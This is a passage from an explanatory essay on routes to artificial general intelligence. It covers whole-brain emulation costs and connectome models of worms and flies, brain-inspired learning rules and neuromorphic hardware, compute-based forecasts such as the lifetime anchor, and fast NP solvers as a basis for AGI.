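Most participants at a workshop that preceded the roadmap thought that a level between 4 and 6 would be enough, which still left a range of seven orders of magnitude in the computing power required. The fastest supercomputer of 2008 managed about 10^15 FLOP per second. The American supercomputer Frontier passed 10^18 in 2022, so the computation for level 4 is now feasible, but level 5 would take thousands of the largest supercomputers.

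Newer estimates for simple neurons are in a similar range but vary a lot. On the website *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues give 10^19 FLOP per second for a human brain and 5 to 10 × 10^15 for a mouse brain, but the full text of their report gives only about 10^14 for the mouse. In either case, they think memory and the links between chips are tighter limits than arithmetic.

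A 2024 simulation from Fudan University was limited by its hardware and, more seriously, by missing data on the brain's wiring. According to Schons, the researchers simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on 14,000 GPUs. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed, mainly because the GPUs spent much of their time waiting for messages from one another. The researchers largely guessed the wiring. They extrapolated it from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show individual neurons, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

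The Human Brain Project had run into the same lack of data. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said in 2009 that a human brain could be simulated within ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose his project as one of two scientific flagships, with a planned budget of around a billion euros over a decade. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 that criticised its narrow aims and its management, and many thought a full simulation premature. The project replaced its leadership in 2015 and concentrated on brain atlases, software and shared computing facilities. It ended in 2023, having spent about 600 million euros, without simulating a human brain in realistic detail.

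Markram's separate Swiss programme, Blue Brain, published a detailed model of a small piece of young rat cortex in 2015. It had about 31,000 neurons, and the team filled in most of their connections with statistical rules derived from a sample. Both efforts showed that researchers can build a very elaborate model long before they have the measurements to make it a copy of any actual brain tissue, but neither showed that emulation is impossible.

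Zanichelli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the whole field, calling its models "severely data-constrained". Researchers very rarely have data on both the wiring and the activity of the same individual's brain, and even then they usually lack the molecular details.

### Why the worm is still unsolved

An ordinary computer has enough power to simulate the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long worm. Biologists published a map of its wiring in 1986, after fifteen years of tracing neurons with coloured pens on printed micrographs. That first map combined parts of several worms, but researchers have since mapped around ten individuals.

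OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, has built a virtual worm that crawls. In the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the neurons to the body but not back, so the worm cannot react to what it touches or smells. BAAIWorm, from 2024, also passes sensory signals back to the neurons. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in great detail and connects them to a body with 96 muscles, which moves towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. But its designers checked only five neurons against direct electrical recordings. They derived the settings of the others by grouping similar neurons, and adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled that of real worms. No model reproduces the full range of a real worm's behaviour, which also includes learning to avoid harmful smells, searching for food and sleeping.

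One reason is that signals don't always follow the wiring. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to switch on individual neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The results often differed from what the anatomy suggested, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they share no synapse with. Up to half of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

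Critics of emulation often cite the worm C. elegans. Schons replies that it is unusually hard to record from. Its head swings nearly twice its own width every second, its body twists into shapes that tracking software cannot follow, and methods developed for one species rarely transfer to another. Many of its neurons also use gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes. These are good reasons to think that a fish larva or a fly could be emulated first. But researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for forty years, which still counts against the idea that wiring is most of what an emulator needs.

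### What fly models can predict

The fly provides the best evidence that a wiring diagram is nonetheless informative. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a model of 127,400 neurons from a map of a female fly's brain. All the neurons are identical, apart from their connections and whether they excite or inhibit. The voltage v of each follows

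dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀)) / T

where v₀ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds and g is the total input from other neurons. Without input, v drifts back to v₀. Each arriving spike raises or lowers g by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, and this effect fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Because g fades faster than v can catch up, one spike through one synapse raises the voltage by only about 0.04 millivolts at its peak. A resting neuron therefore fires only if spikes arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses at nearly the same time.

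The 0.275 was the only number that the team adjusted. They took the others from earlier experiments and models.

Switching on the model's sugar-sensing neurons activated a motor neuron, MN9, that helps a fly extend its proboscis to feed. When the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, the same input activated MN9 in only one of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring. The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons would suppress feeding, although earlier work had linked them to an attraction to mild salt. Experiments on living flies confirmed the prediction.

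Of the 164 predictions that the team could test, 91% were right. These were yes-or-no predictions about two circuits, for feeding and for grooming the antennae, such as whether a neuron responds to sugar or whether silencing it reduces feeding. The figure does not measure how much of a fly's behaviour or brain activity the model reproduces.

Most of the predictions, 106 in all, came from a single experiment in which the team activated one type of neuron at a time and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted movement for 11 types, of which 10 produced it, and missed four others that also did, so 101 of the 106 predictions were correct. But since only 14 types had any effect, always predicting "no effect" would have been correct 92 times. Without this experiment, the model's accuracy falls to 84%, which is still good for a model with one adjustable number.

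The model's errors also show some of what it leaves out. Every neuron in it is silent until something excites it, so activating an inhibitory neuron on its own cannot affect the others, whereas in a real fly it may release other neurons from inhibition. The model also lacks neuropeptides (small protein-like signalling molecules), and it misjudged a cell type called Usnea that uses them. When the team disabled a gene that these cells need to make neuropeptides, feeding fell, just as it did when they silenced the cells altogether.

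Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the visual system that detects motion. They fixed the wiring from electron microscope data. Jakob Macke, one of the team, told Michigan Public (2024) that a connectome shows how information could flow from one place to another but not which route it takes. The model still had 734 unknown numbers, including how quickly each type of neuron responds and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of types. To find values that would let the circuit do its job, the team trained the network to detect motion in film clips, in the same way that engineers train an ordinary neural network.

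The researchers used no recordings of neural activity to train the networks, so they could check the results against 26 earlier experimental studies. The majority prediction of the ten best networks was correct about whether each of 32 cell types prefers light or dark, and about which cells detect motion. These predictions depended on both the wiring and the training. Networks with the right wiring but random settings still got most light and dark preferences right but did poorly on the direction of motion. Networks trained without detailed wiring also gave poor predictions.

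Even with both, the 50 networks the team trained did not all reach the same answer. In some, a cell type that detects upward motion in real flies responded to downward motion instead, and in others it did not respond to direction at all. The training task barely distinguished these groups, with average errors of 5.297 for the correct networks, 5.316 for the reversed ones and 5.357 for those with no response to direction. A recording from that one cell type would have been enough to choose between them. For a function such as memory, it is much less clear what task to train on, or which few recordings would be enough to identify the correct network.

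According to Zanichelli and colleagues, an emulation must include nearly all of the animal's neurons, an accurate connectome and a variety of cell types. Neither Shiu's model nor Lappalainen's meets this standard. Shiu's lacks the variety of cell types, and Lappalainen's covers only one function of the visual system.

### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Philip Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly controlled by a digital brain. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* quotes the company's announcement, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon combined a published brain connectome, part of a model of the visual system and a physical model of a fly's body, then used reinforcement learning to make the parts work together.

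Eon claimed less in its technical description, where it conceded that the visual activity in the video was "somewhat decorative" and that it had chosen some links between brain and body "somewhat arbitrarily" by hand.

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded by releasing results from an experiment her team had begun the previous December. The team connected a simulated worm nervous system to a virtual fly body and used reinforcement learning to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The resulting "digital sphinx" also walked realistically. Worms have no legs, so the ability to walk came from the training and not from the worm's wiring. Srinivas Turaga, who co-led the work on the visual system, told The Transmitter that any random network might do the same in Eon's fly, and that nobody outside Eon can check because the company has not published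 the details. Shiu partly agreed, saying that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

The same confusion returned in September 2026, after the release of the male fly's wiring diagram. Hobbyists used the data to play video games, including Doom and Super Mario 64. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes one video in which Mario jumps about and repeatedly bumps into walls.

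In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains that some of these projects train a flexible program on top of the connectome, while others adjust the strengths of the connectome's connections until it plays the game. He argues that the connectome is irrelevant in both cases. The fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber was trained on a single song, could not play others and made little use of what it saw. Mineault's examples are the hobby projects, but his explanation also applies to Eon's fly to whatever extent training and hand-picked links produced its walking.

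Researchers can test whether a simulated brain's wiring causes a behaviour by scrambling the wiring, repeating any training, and seeing whether the behaviour survives. If it does, the wiring did not cause it. When Shiu and colleagues ran this test on their 2024 model, the feeding response disappeared in 99 of 100 scrambled brains. Eon has not published a comparable test for walking, so its simulated fly is useful engineering but not evidence that anyone has copied a fly's mind.

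### From a fly to a mouse and a human

The male map is still a considerable achievement. Berg and colleagues published the final version in *Cell* in September 2026. It covers about 166,700 neurons and is the first finished map of a fly's brain still joined to its nerve cord, which carries signals to and from the legs and wings. Both the 2025 preprint and MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* put the human labour at 44 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 32 minutes per neuron, close to the 20 to 30 minutes that Schons gives for proofreading one fly neuron.

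In proportion to the number of neurons, a mouse with 70 million would take about 18,500 person-years:

44 × 70,000,000 / 166,700 ≈ 18,500

A human brain with 86 billion would take nearly 23 million. But a mouse neuron is far larger and more branched than a fly's, and Schons says that proofreading one can take 40 hours or more. Other ways of scaling up therefore give very different results:

| Method of scaling | Mouse, person-years | Human, person-years |
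|---|---|---|
| By number of neurons | 18,500 | 23 million |
| By volume of tissue | 240,000 | Over 500 million |
| At 40 hours per neuron | 1.4 million | 1.7 billion |

All of these estimates assume the tools used for the fly, but tools are already improving. Schons reports that Google's newer tracing software, PATHFINDER, reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. This would cut the estimate for the mouse from 1.4 million person-years to 17,500, almost exactly the original naive estimate. The agreement is a coincidence, but it shows that these totals depend much more on the time per neuron than on the number of neurons.

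In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost 200 to 300 million dollars, that proofreading would cost another 7 to 21 billion, and that the work would take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks recent advances could allow it to be done in about five years for 100 million dollars, though later in the same essay he puts the cost of a first mouse map in the "low hundreds of millions".

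An 80-fold saving would cut Wellcome's proofreading bill to between about 90 and 260 million dollars. With imaging added, the total fits the higher of Schons's two figures. But Wellcome's original estimate works out at only 100 to 300 dollars per neuron, while Schons says proofreading a rodent neuron costs about 1,000 dollars. At that price, the same saving would leave a bill of 875 million dollars. Reaching a total of 100 million would also require much cheaper imaging. Schons hopes to achieve this with expansion microscopy, and to simplify tracing with a method from the non-profit E11 Bio that gives each neuron its own combination of coloured protein labels.

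Nobody has yet combined these methods on a whole mouse brain, so the lower prices are projections. Researchers have densely reconstructed at most a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in one piece, about 0.2% of the whole, and have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons in it. In a human brain sample of similar size, they had fully proofread 104 of about 16,000 cells.

Schons estimates that a first human map would cost roughly 100 billion dollars, about 1,000 times the mouse figure. He nevertheless suggests that a complete human emulation might cost tens of billions, which would require mapping to become cheaper still. Storing the images would also be a large project. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, they would fill more than a zettabyte (10^21 bytes), even at one byte per voxel. These cost and engineering obstacles could shrink. Januszewski and Jain, who work on mapping brains at Google,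 say that a map of the human brain is not yet possible.

Recording a living brain's activity is a more distant prospect than mapping a dead brain, which can be sliced and scanned over years. The living brain has to survive the measurement, and light and electrodes reach only part of it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose measuring everything in worms, flies and fish larvae, learning how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, and then applying those rules to larger brains. Researchers have begun to collect the necessary data, and Google and its partners have released a preliminary dataset that combines the activity and the structure of the same larval zebrafish brain. It is not yet known whether rules learned from a fish would hold in human cortex.

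### What the wiring leaves out

Nobody knows how precisely researchers would have to measure synaptic strengths to emulate a brain. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, where they knew the true answer. They copied only the pattern of connections from each network, trained the copy on the same task, and compared the activity of individual neurons. When each neuron had 10% of the possible connections, the median correlation between copy and original was 0.85. At 80% it fell to 0.38. Adding even noisy estimates of the strengths raised it above 0.9 in every case. Rough estimates may therefore be enough for some circuits. The test was easy, however, because the originals were simple, their task was clear and the copies had the right kind of neuron from the start.

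A brain also uses chemical signals that do not follow its wiring. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, and experiments have matched 461 pairs of peptide and receptor. Some neuropeptides act within seconds and others over hours, and they can change how whole groups of neurons respond. No worm simulation that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes them. Researchers can track only a small fraction of the hundreds of such molecules in a living brain, so modellers often cannot tell whether a wrong prediction comes from an inaccurate synapse count or a missing chemical.

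Plasticity, the way connections change with experience, matters most for general intelligence. A map shows the connections at the moment of death but not the rules by which they would have changed. An emulation with fixed connections might start with everything the original had learned, but it could not form lasting new memories, like a person with severe amnesia. Flies are a poor guide to this problem because much of a fly's behavior depends on wiring that varies little between flies, while learning shapes much more of a mammal's cortex. A Columbia University team has used a partial connectome of the elephantnose fish to help explain how one circuit in its hindbrain learns to predict sensory signals. Januszewski and Jain, whose group helped with the mapping, call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. The model covers only one circuit, and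 a human emulation would need the learning rules for the whole brain.

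## Can the brain's methods be borrowed without copying the brain?

Brain emulation has to reproduce how a circuit works, whereas brain-inspired AI only has to reproduce what the circuit achieves. A lobster's stomach shows how different these tasks can be. A cluster of about thirty neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion, generates the rhythm that drives its muscles. Neuroscientists have known the wiring for decades and still cannot fully explain how the rhythm arises. An engineer who needs a rhythm can write one line of code:

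y = sin(ωt + φ)

In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes generalizes from this example, which he takes from a history of neuroscience by Matthew Cobb. Natural selection keeps whatever works, however odd the mechanism. In a 1996 experiment by Adrian Thompson, artificial evolution designed a circuit of just 37 logic gates that seemed too simple for its task. It behaved differently on supposedly identical chips, and some of its parts influenced each other through stray electrical effects. Byrnes expects neurons to be full of similar side effects, and he doubts anyone will soon explain every detail of even a worm's nervous system. But a circuit that helps an animal survive must exploit some regularity in the world, and Byrnes thinks people can understand that regularity and write ordinary code that exploits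 it too.

He is most confident about the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he regards as a fairly uniform machine for learning and prediction. He is less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, because an instinct there might help in 500 ancestral situations, harm in 499 others and have no simple explanation. He expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to work out than the nervous system of a 100-neuron worm. Engineers know which human abilities they want, such as conversation and invention, but any detail of the worm's nervous system might matter in a situation that arises once in five generations.

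The main difficulty is that nobody yet knows which details of the cortex are incidental to intelligence. In *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (Quanta Magazine, 2025), Srikanth Ramaswamy, who runs a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, says that researchers still need to find the useful level of detail. For example, chemicals that change how whole circuits behave might be essential to flexible learning, or they might do something that a programmer could do with one variable. An artificial network needs five to eight layers to match the behaviour of even a single biological neuron.

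Byrnes's lobster example works because everyone agrees that the ganglion's job is to make a rhythm. But an engineer can know that the cortex can hold a conversation without knowing which of its operations make that possible. An engineer who starts from the ability alone isn't borrowing anything from the brain. Byrnes describes his hope of success within a few decades as a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling".

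### What AI took from neuroscience

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, and showed that networks of such devices could calculate. Cobb told Quanta Magazine that their framework is "complete rubbish" as an account of real nervous systems, but engineers still got the artificial neuron from it.

The psychologist Donald Hebb added an idea about learning in 1949, that brain pathways grow stronger with use. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt publicised the perceptron, a machine that learned to predict whether the next hole in a punched card would be on the left or the right. It learned by changing the weights of its connections, but its rule differed from Hebb's:

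Hebb: change in weight ∝ input × output
Perceptron: change in weight ∝ input × error

Hebb's rule adjusts a connection using only the activity of the two neurons it joins. The perceptron's rule also needs someone to supply the correct answer, so even the perceptron borrowed only loosely from the brain.

Convolutional networks, which recognise objects in images, are a clearer case. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of cats and found layers of neurons that respond to increasingly complex features, starting with lines. Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network on this plan in 1980, and later researchers trained similar networks far more effectively. Each unit in such a network responds to a small patch of the image, as cells in the visual cortex do. But the network also uses the same weights at every position, which saves memory and lets it recognise an edge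 anywhere. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018) points out that there is no evidence of the brain sharing weights in this way.

The Transmitter reports that networks trained only to recognise images respond to pictures in ways that predict activity in monkeys' brains. This suggests that some of the brain's solutions follow from the task, so engineers can reach them without copying the brain.

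Research on reward produced an exchange in both directions. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto drew on psychologists' theories of animal learning to develop temporal-difference learning, in which a program learns to predict future reward. At each step it calculates a prediction error:

error = reward now + new prediction − old prediction

Suppose a light always comes one step before a drop of juice worth 1. At first the prediction stays at 0 when the light comes on, so the juice causes an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After training, the light raises the prediction from 0 to 1, so the light causes an error of 1. The juice now causes no error (1 + 0 − 1 = 0), but if it doesn't arrive, the error is −1.

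In the 1990s, theorists noticed that this equation fitted Wolfram Schultz's recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons. The neurons first fired in response to unexpected juice. With training, they responded to the signal instead, and fell briefly silent when expected juice did not come. In 2017, DeepMind researchers improved game-playing programs by having them predict a range of possible rewards instead of an average. Three years later, DeepMind and Harvard researchers reported signs of the same scheme in mouse dopamine neurons. This is good evidence for Byrnes's claim that a messy biological system can do something simple, but the equation came before the discovery in the brain.

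Neuroscience can get too much credit for ideas in AI. *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay in The Transmitter, includes dropout in its list of ideas from neuroscience and links it to the unreliability of synapses. Dropout switches off random units during training, but the researchers who introduced it compared it to the mixing of genes in sexual reproduction.

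### Backpropagation and the transformer

In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues popularised backpropagation, the standard method of tracing an error back to each weight. According to Quanta Magazine, the method did not come directly from neuroscience.

Take a network with just two connections in a row. The input is 1, the first weight is 0.5 and the second is 2, so the output is 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the right answer is 3, the output is 2 too low. Raising the first weight slightly raises the output by twice as much, because the second weight doubles it. Backpropagation therefore adjusts the first weight in proportion to

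error × second weight × input = 2 × 2 × 1 = 4

and the second in proportion to error × its own input = 2 × 0.5 = 1.

To correct an early weight, backpropagation uses the values of later weights on the same path. A computer can look those values up, but no known mechanism in the brain transmits the strength of a later synapse to an earlier one. Researchers call this the weight transport problem. Backpropagation also has to store every unit's activity until the error arrives, and it needs outputs that change smoothly, whereas a neuron either fires or doesn't.

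The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the design behind today's large language models. According to an essay in The Transmitter, recurrent networks had previously looked like the way forward for language. These keep an internal state and update it with every word, much as a brain's activity carries information from one moment to the next. A transformer instead compares all the words in a text with one another and tags each with its position. It has no separate working memory, so it adds each new word to the text and works from that text. Its "attention" step multiplies one set of activities by another, while neurons are usually thought to multiply activities by connection strengths.

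Language models consist of simple units with adjustable connections, an idea taken from neuroscience, but the methods that made them trainable at scale came mostly from mathematics and engineering. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, find no biological constraint in either the transformer's structure or its training. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025), in a survey written for a university course, say that transformer attention mirrors mechanisms in the cortex, but a similarity noticed afterwards does not show that the design came from the brain.

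### Do more brain-like learning rules work better?

Many researchers have tried to replace backpropagation with something a brain could do. Feedback alignment sends errors backwards through fixed random weights. In the two-connection example, it might replace the second weight, 2, with 0.7 when correcting the first. The correction would have the wrong size but the right direction. In larger networks, the forward weights tend to adapt until the random feedback becomes useful. Target propagation instead uses learned feedback connections to compute a target activity for each layer.

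Bartunov and colleagues tested these rules in 2018. Several came close to backpropagation's accuracy on small sets of handwritten digits and simple photographs. On ImageNet, where a network has to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, feedback alignment got 6.9% right and the best version of target propagation 1.7%, against 28.6% for backpropagation. Random guessing would get 0.1%. Backpropagation itself did badly because the team avoided weight sharing to keep the networks more biologically realistic. The team warned that engineers had spent years tuning network designs for backpropagation, and that similar effort might help the other rules.

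Later rules did much better. *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) tested feedback weights that share only the signs of the forward weights, and Al Mubasher and Awad put the result within a few percentage points of backpropagation on ImageNet. Their survey also collects the strongest results since then:

| Learning rule | ImageNet accuracy | Backpropagation |
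|---|---|---|
| Weight Mirror (2019) | 76.6% | 77.1% |
| Product Feedback Alignment (2024) | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| A version of Forward-Forward (2025) | 26.2% | 76.2% |

Weight Mirror adjusts the feedback weights until they align with the forward ones, so it calculates nearly the same thing as backpropagation. In Forward-Forward, each layer learns to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to false ones, and the network sends no errors backward. The backpropagation figure in the Forward-Forward row comes from a standard network trained separately, so that comparison is rougher than the others. Still, the rules that do well on ImageNet are those that closely approximate backpropagation, and Al Mubasher and Awad found no strictly local rule that matches backpropagation on ImageNet or on a large language model.

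The newest experiments have narrowed the gap with backpropagation on easier tests. *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (2026) reports that a local rule related to Hebb's reaches 42.3% on Tiny ImageNet, a set with 200 categories, well ahead of a recent rival of similar size. *Biologically Plausible Learning via Bidirectional Spike-Based Distillation* (2025) claims results comparable to backpropagation on five small image sets. But its backpropagation network scored only 57.8% on the hardest set, which is poor by current standards, so matching it shows little about how the rule would perform in a strong network. *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (2026) still found a small gap on two simple image sets, even when backpropagation trained the output layer.

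Neuroscientists have a reason to study these rules even if they never beat backpropagation, because they want to know how brains learn. A brain-like rule is useful for building AGI only if it has some advantage over backpropagation, such as learning from fewer examples or using less energy. Some of these rules need much more compute. One form of predictive coding, in which each layer learns from errors in the predictions it receives, matches backpropagation's accuracy on small image sets but uses about 100 times the compute.

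### Spiking networks and neuromorphic chips

The units of a spiking network send pulses when they reach a threshold, like the neurons in Shiu and colleagues' fly model. This makes the network hard to train with backpropagation, because a small change in a weight usually has no effect on the output and occasionally makes a pulse appear or vanish. Engineers work around this by treating the threshold as smooth during training.

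With this trick, a spiking transformer called QKFormer reached 85.7% accuracy on ImageNet, about as good as an ordinary transformer of modest size. Training with a rule observed in real synapses has achieved much less. The rule strengthens a connection if its input fires up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving neuron, and weakens it if the order is reversed. In 2015 a network of 6,400 excitatory neurons trained this way recognised 95% of handwritten digits, which is an easy test. Spiking networks have therefore become competitive by using a learning method that is less like the brain's.

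The main potential advantage of neuromorphic chips is lower energy use. A conventional processor uses energy moving numbers between memory and the circuits that do arithmetic. Neuromorphic chips place memory beside the processing units and do most of their work only when a spike arrives. Intel's Hala Point system, from 2024, combines 1,152 such chips and can run more than a billion artificial neurons.

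Al Mubasher and Awad cite a test in which Intel's earlier chip, Loihi, was up to 100,000 times faster than a general-purpose processor and used up to a million times less energy. The task, describing a signal with as few components as possible, suits Loihi well, and the test did not compare it with a chip designed for AI. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well Loihi would run a language model. Engineers also usually train large spiking networks on ordinary graphics chips and then move them to neuromorphic hardware.

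Supporters of brain-like methods can reasonably object that the competition with backpropagation is unfair. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, uses the term "hardware lottery" for the way an idea's success depends on the chips available to test it. Graphics chips are very good at the large matrix multiplications that backpropagation needs, but poor at irregular, local updates. Hardware better suited to those updates might make some biologically plausible learning rules practical, but nobody has yet found a rule that would train a large model well on it.

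Byrnes doubts that neuromorphic chips will matter for AGI. He estimates that a machine could use about 10,000 times as much energy as a brain before its electricity cost as much per hour as a minimum-wage worker. A brain runs on 20 watts, so the machine would draw 200 kilowatts, which costs $20 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is affordable for office work, but a robot's battery could not supply that much power.

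### An AI based on a theory of the cortex

The Thousand Brains Project tries to borrow the organisation of the cortex instead of its signals. Its founder, Jeff Hawkins, thinks that the cortex consists of thousands of similar columns, and that each column learns its own models of objects. For example, as a finger moves over a cup, a column records what the finger feels at each location relative to the cup. Columns that sense different parts then in effect vote on what the object is.

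The project's open-source software, Monty, follows this plan. It explores objects with simulated sensors and stores features together with their locations. It can learn a new object without retraining on all the old ones, an advantage over ordinary networks, which tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones. So far, the tests mostly involve recognising household objects and estimating their orientation. Al Mubasher and Awad describe only small-scale demonstrations of Hawkins's earlier system, hierarchical temporal memory. Nobody has shown that either approach extends to language, mathematics or planning, although both should if all of the cortex works in the same way.

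### How much of the brain's design is in the genome?

In a 2019 paper, *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. The genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, which takes two bits to store, so the total is 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes. A brain has roughly 10^14 connections. Naming one target among 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, so a full list would need

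36 × 10^14 = 3.6 × 10^15 bits

or about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome must therefore contain compact rules for growing a brain, and development and experience fill in the rest.

This gives some support to the search for general principles, since evolution cannot have specified each human synapse separately. But a newborn's brain need not be blank, because simple growth rules can produce elaborate circuits, just as a short program can draw an intricate pattern. Zador emphasises how much animals can do with little or no learning, such as a foal that stands within hours of birth. In his view, much of the structure that makes animals learn so quickly evolved, and AI researchers should look for similar structure instead of relying on learning alone.

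The argument also does not show that the brain's learning algorithm would be easy to find. The genome's size limits the length of the instructions, but a 750-megabyte program can still be extremely complicated, and natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce this one.

One estimate in Cotra's *Biological Anchors* assumed a model with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes and, as Epoch AI explains, training examples that each last several years. Byrnes thinks this misreads the genome, which he compares to a learning program's source code rather than to the weights the program learns.

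### How much computation does a lifetime of learning take?

If engineers found the brain's learning algorithm, the amount of computation a brain performs during childhood might indicate how much the algorithm would need. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) considers several ways to estimate the brain's rate of computation. The main method multiplies the number of spikes that arrive at synapses each second, between 10^13 and 10^15, by 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain's abilities, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is required below 10%.

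These figures are lower than most estimates for emulation because Carlsmith asked how much computing power is enough to perform the brain's tasks, not how much it takes to reproduce a particular brain. He assumed the computer has the right software and enough memory, and warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on the answer.

Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so at the middle rate a person's brain performs the equivalent of

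10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

by the age of thirty. The largest published estimate for training an AI model is about 5 × 10^26. The comparison depends heavily on the brain's rate:

| Brain's rate (FLOP per second) | Total over 10^9 seconds | Largest training estimate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 50,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 500 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 5 |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 0.0005 |

Cotra called this estimate the lifetime anchor. She multiplied the middle figure by about 1,000 because she assumed that computers would learn less efficiently than brains. She gave the result only 5% of the weight in her forecast, partly because neural networks already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. She also noted that if 10^24 FLOP were enough, somebody could have built transformative AI (AI that could transform the economy) by 2019. DeepMind had used about 10^23 FLOP to train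 AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, and ten times as much computation would have cost only about $10 million.

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Byrnes defends the figure on the assumption that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm that is very different from today's neural networks, that people could understand, and that nobody has found yet. Under these assumptions, the data needs of existing networks are irrelevant, because a brain-like algorithm should learn about as much as a brain does from the same experience. The failure to build transformative AI by 2019 isn't evidence against the figure either, because companies didn't have the algorithm.

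Byrnes also rejects the factor of 1,000, which Cotra based partly on Christiano's comparison of engineered devices with living organs. He argues that the factor counts the inefficiency of computers twice, because Carlsmith had already converted the brain's activity into computer operations. He expects the true factor to be well below 1. Running an algorithm directly usually takes far less work than simulating the neurons that run it, just as a laptop multiplies two numbers much faster than it could simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator.

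Byrnes's conclusion follows from his assumptions, but he says he doesn't fully believe them. They also make his argument hard to test with large training runs. Even Cotra's adjusted figure of 10^27 FLOP is only twice the largest published training estimate, but if a run of that size failed to produce AGI, Byrnes could still say it used the wrong algorithm. A brain-inspired method would provide better evidence if it learned a wide range of skills from roughly as much experience as a child has, but none of the plausible learning rules tested so far comes close to that.

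If Byrnes is right, the obstacle is a missing idea rather than a shortage of chips. He gives at least a 25% chance that, once someone finds the algorithm, companies could turn it into transformative AI within ten years and train the system for less than 10 million dollars. Those ten years start at the discovery, and its date can't be predicted from a computing budget.

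## Would a fast enough constraint solver be generally intelligent?

A program that quickly solved every NP-complete problem could probably serve as the core of an AGI. It would use the same search to find patterns in data, plan actions and prove theorems. Most theorists think no such program can exist, but the argument helps show which part of learning is hard.

### From Gödel's letter to the Master Algorithm

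The logician Kurt Gödel described the mathematical part of the argument in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. He asked whether a machine could find proofs of length n in a number of steps that grows only as n or n². If so, he wrote, machines could completely replace mathematicians' mental effort on yes-or-no questions.

*The Limits of Quantum Computers* (Aaronson, 2008) applies this to Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. A computer can easily check a proof written out in full detail, so "Is there a proof of at most a million symbols?" is an NP problem. If the answer is no, one can ask again with ten million symbols, or a billion. Gödel thought that if there was no proof within a large enough limit, nobody would have a reason to keep thinking about the problem.

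Aaronson's earlier survey *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* extended the argument to learning. A fast solver could find the smallest circuit that outputs the history of the stock market, the human genome or the works of Shakespeare. He reasoned that we can understand what we can compress, and predict what we can understand, so people could conceivably analyse these circuits to get rich, retrace evolution or generate a 38th play.

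Aaronson cites Eric Baum's *What Is Thought?* (2004), which argues that much of what people call insight or intelligence is the ability to find short descriptions of sensory data. On this view, the human mind is a collection of data-compression tricks accumulated over a billion years of evolution, and a fast enough solver would find the shortest descriptions, which people only approximate.

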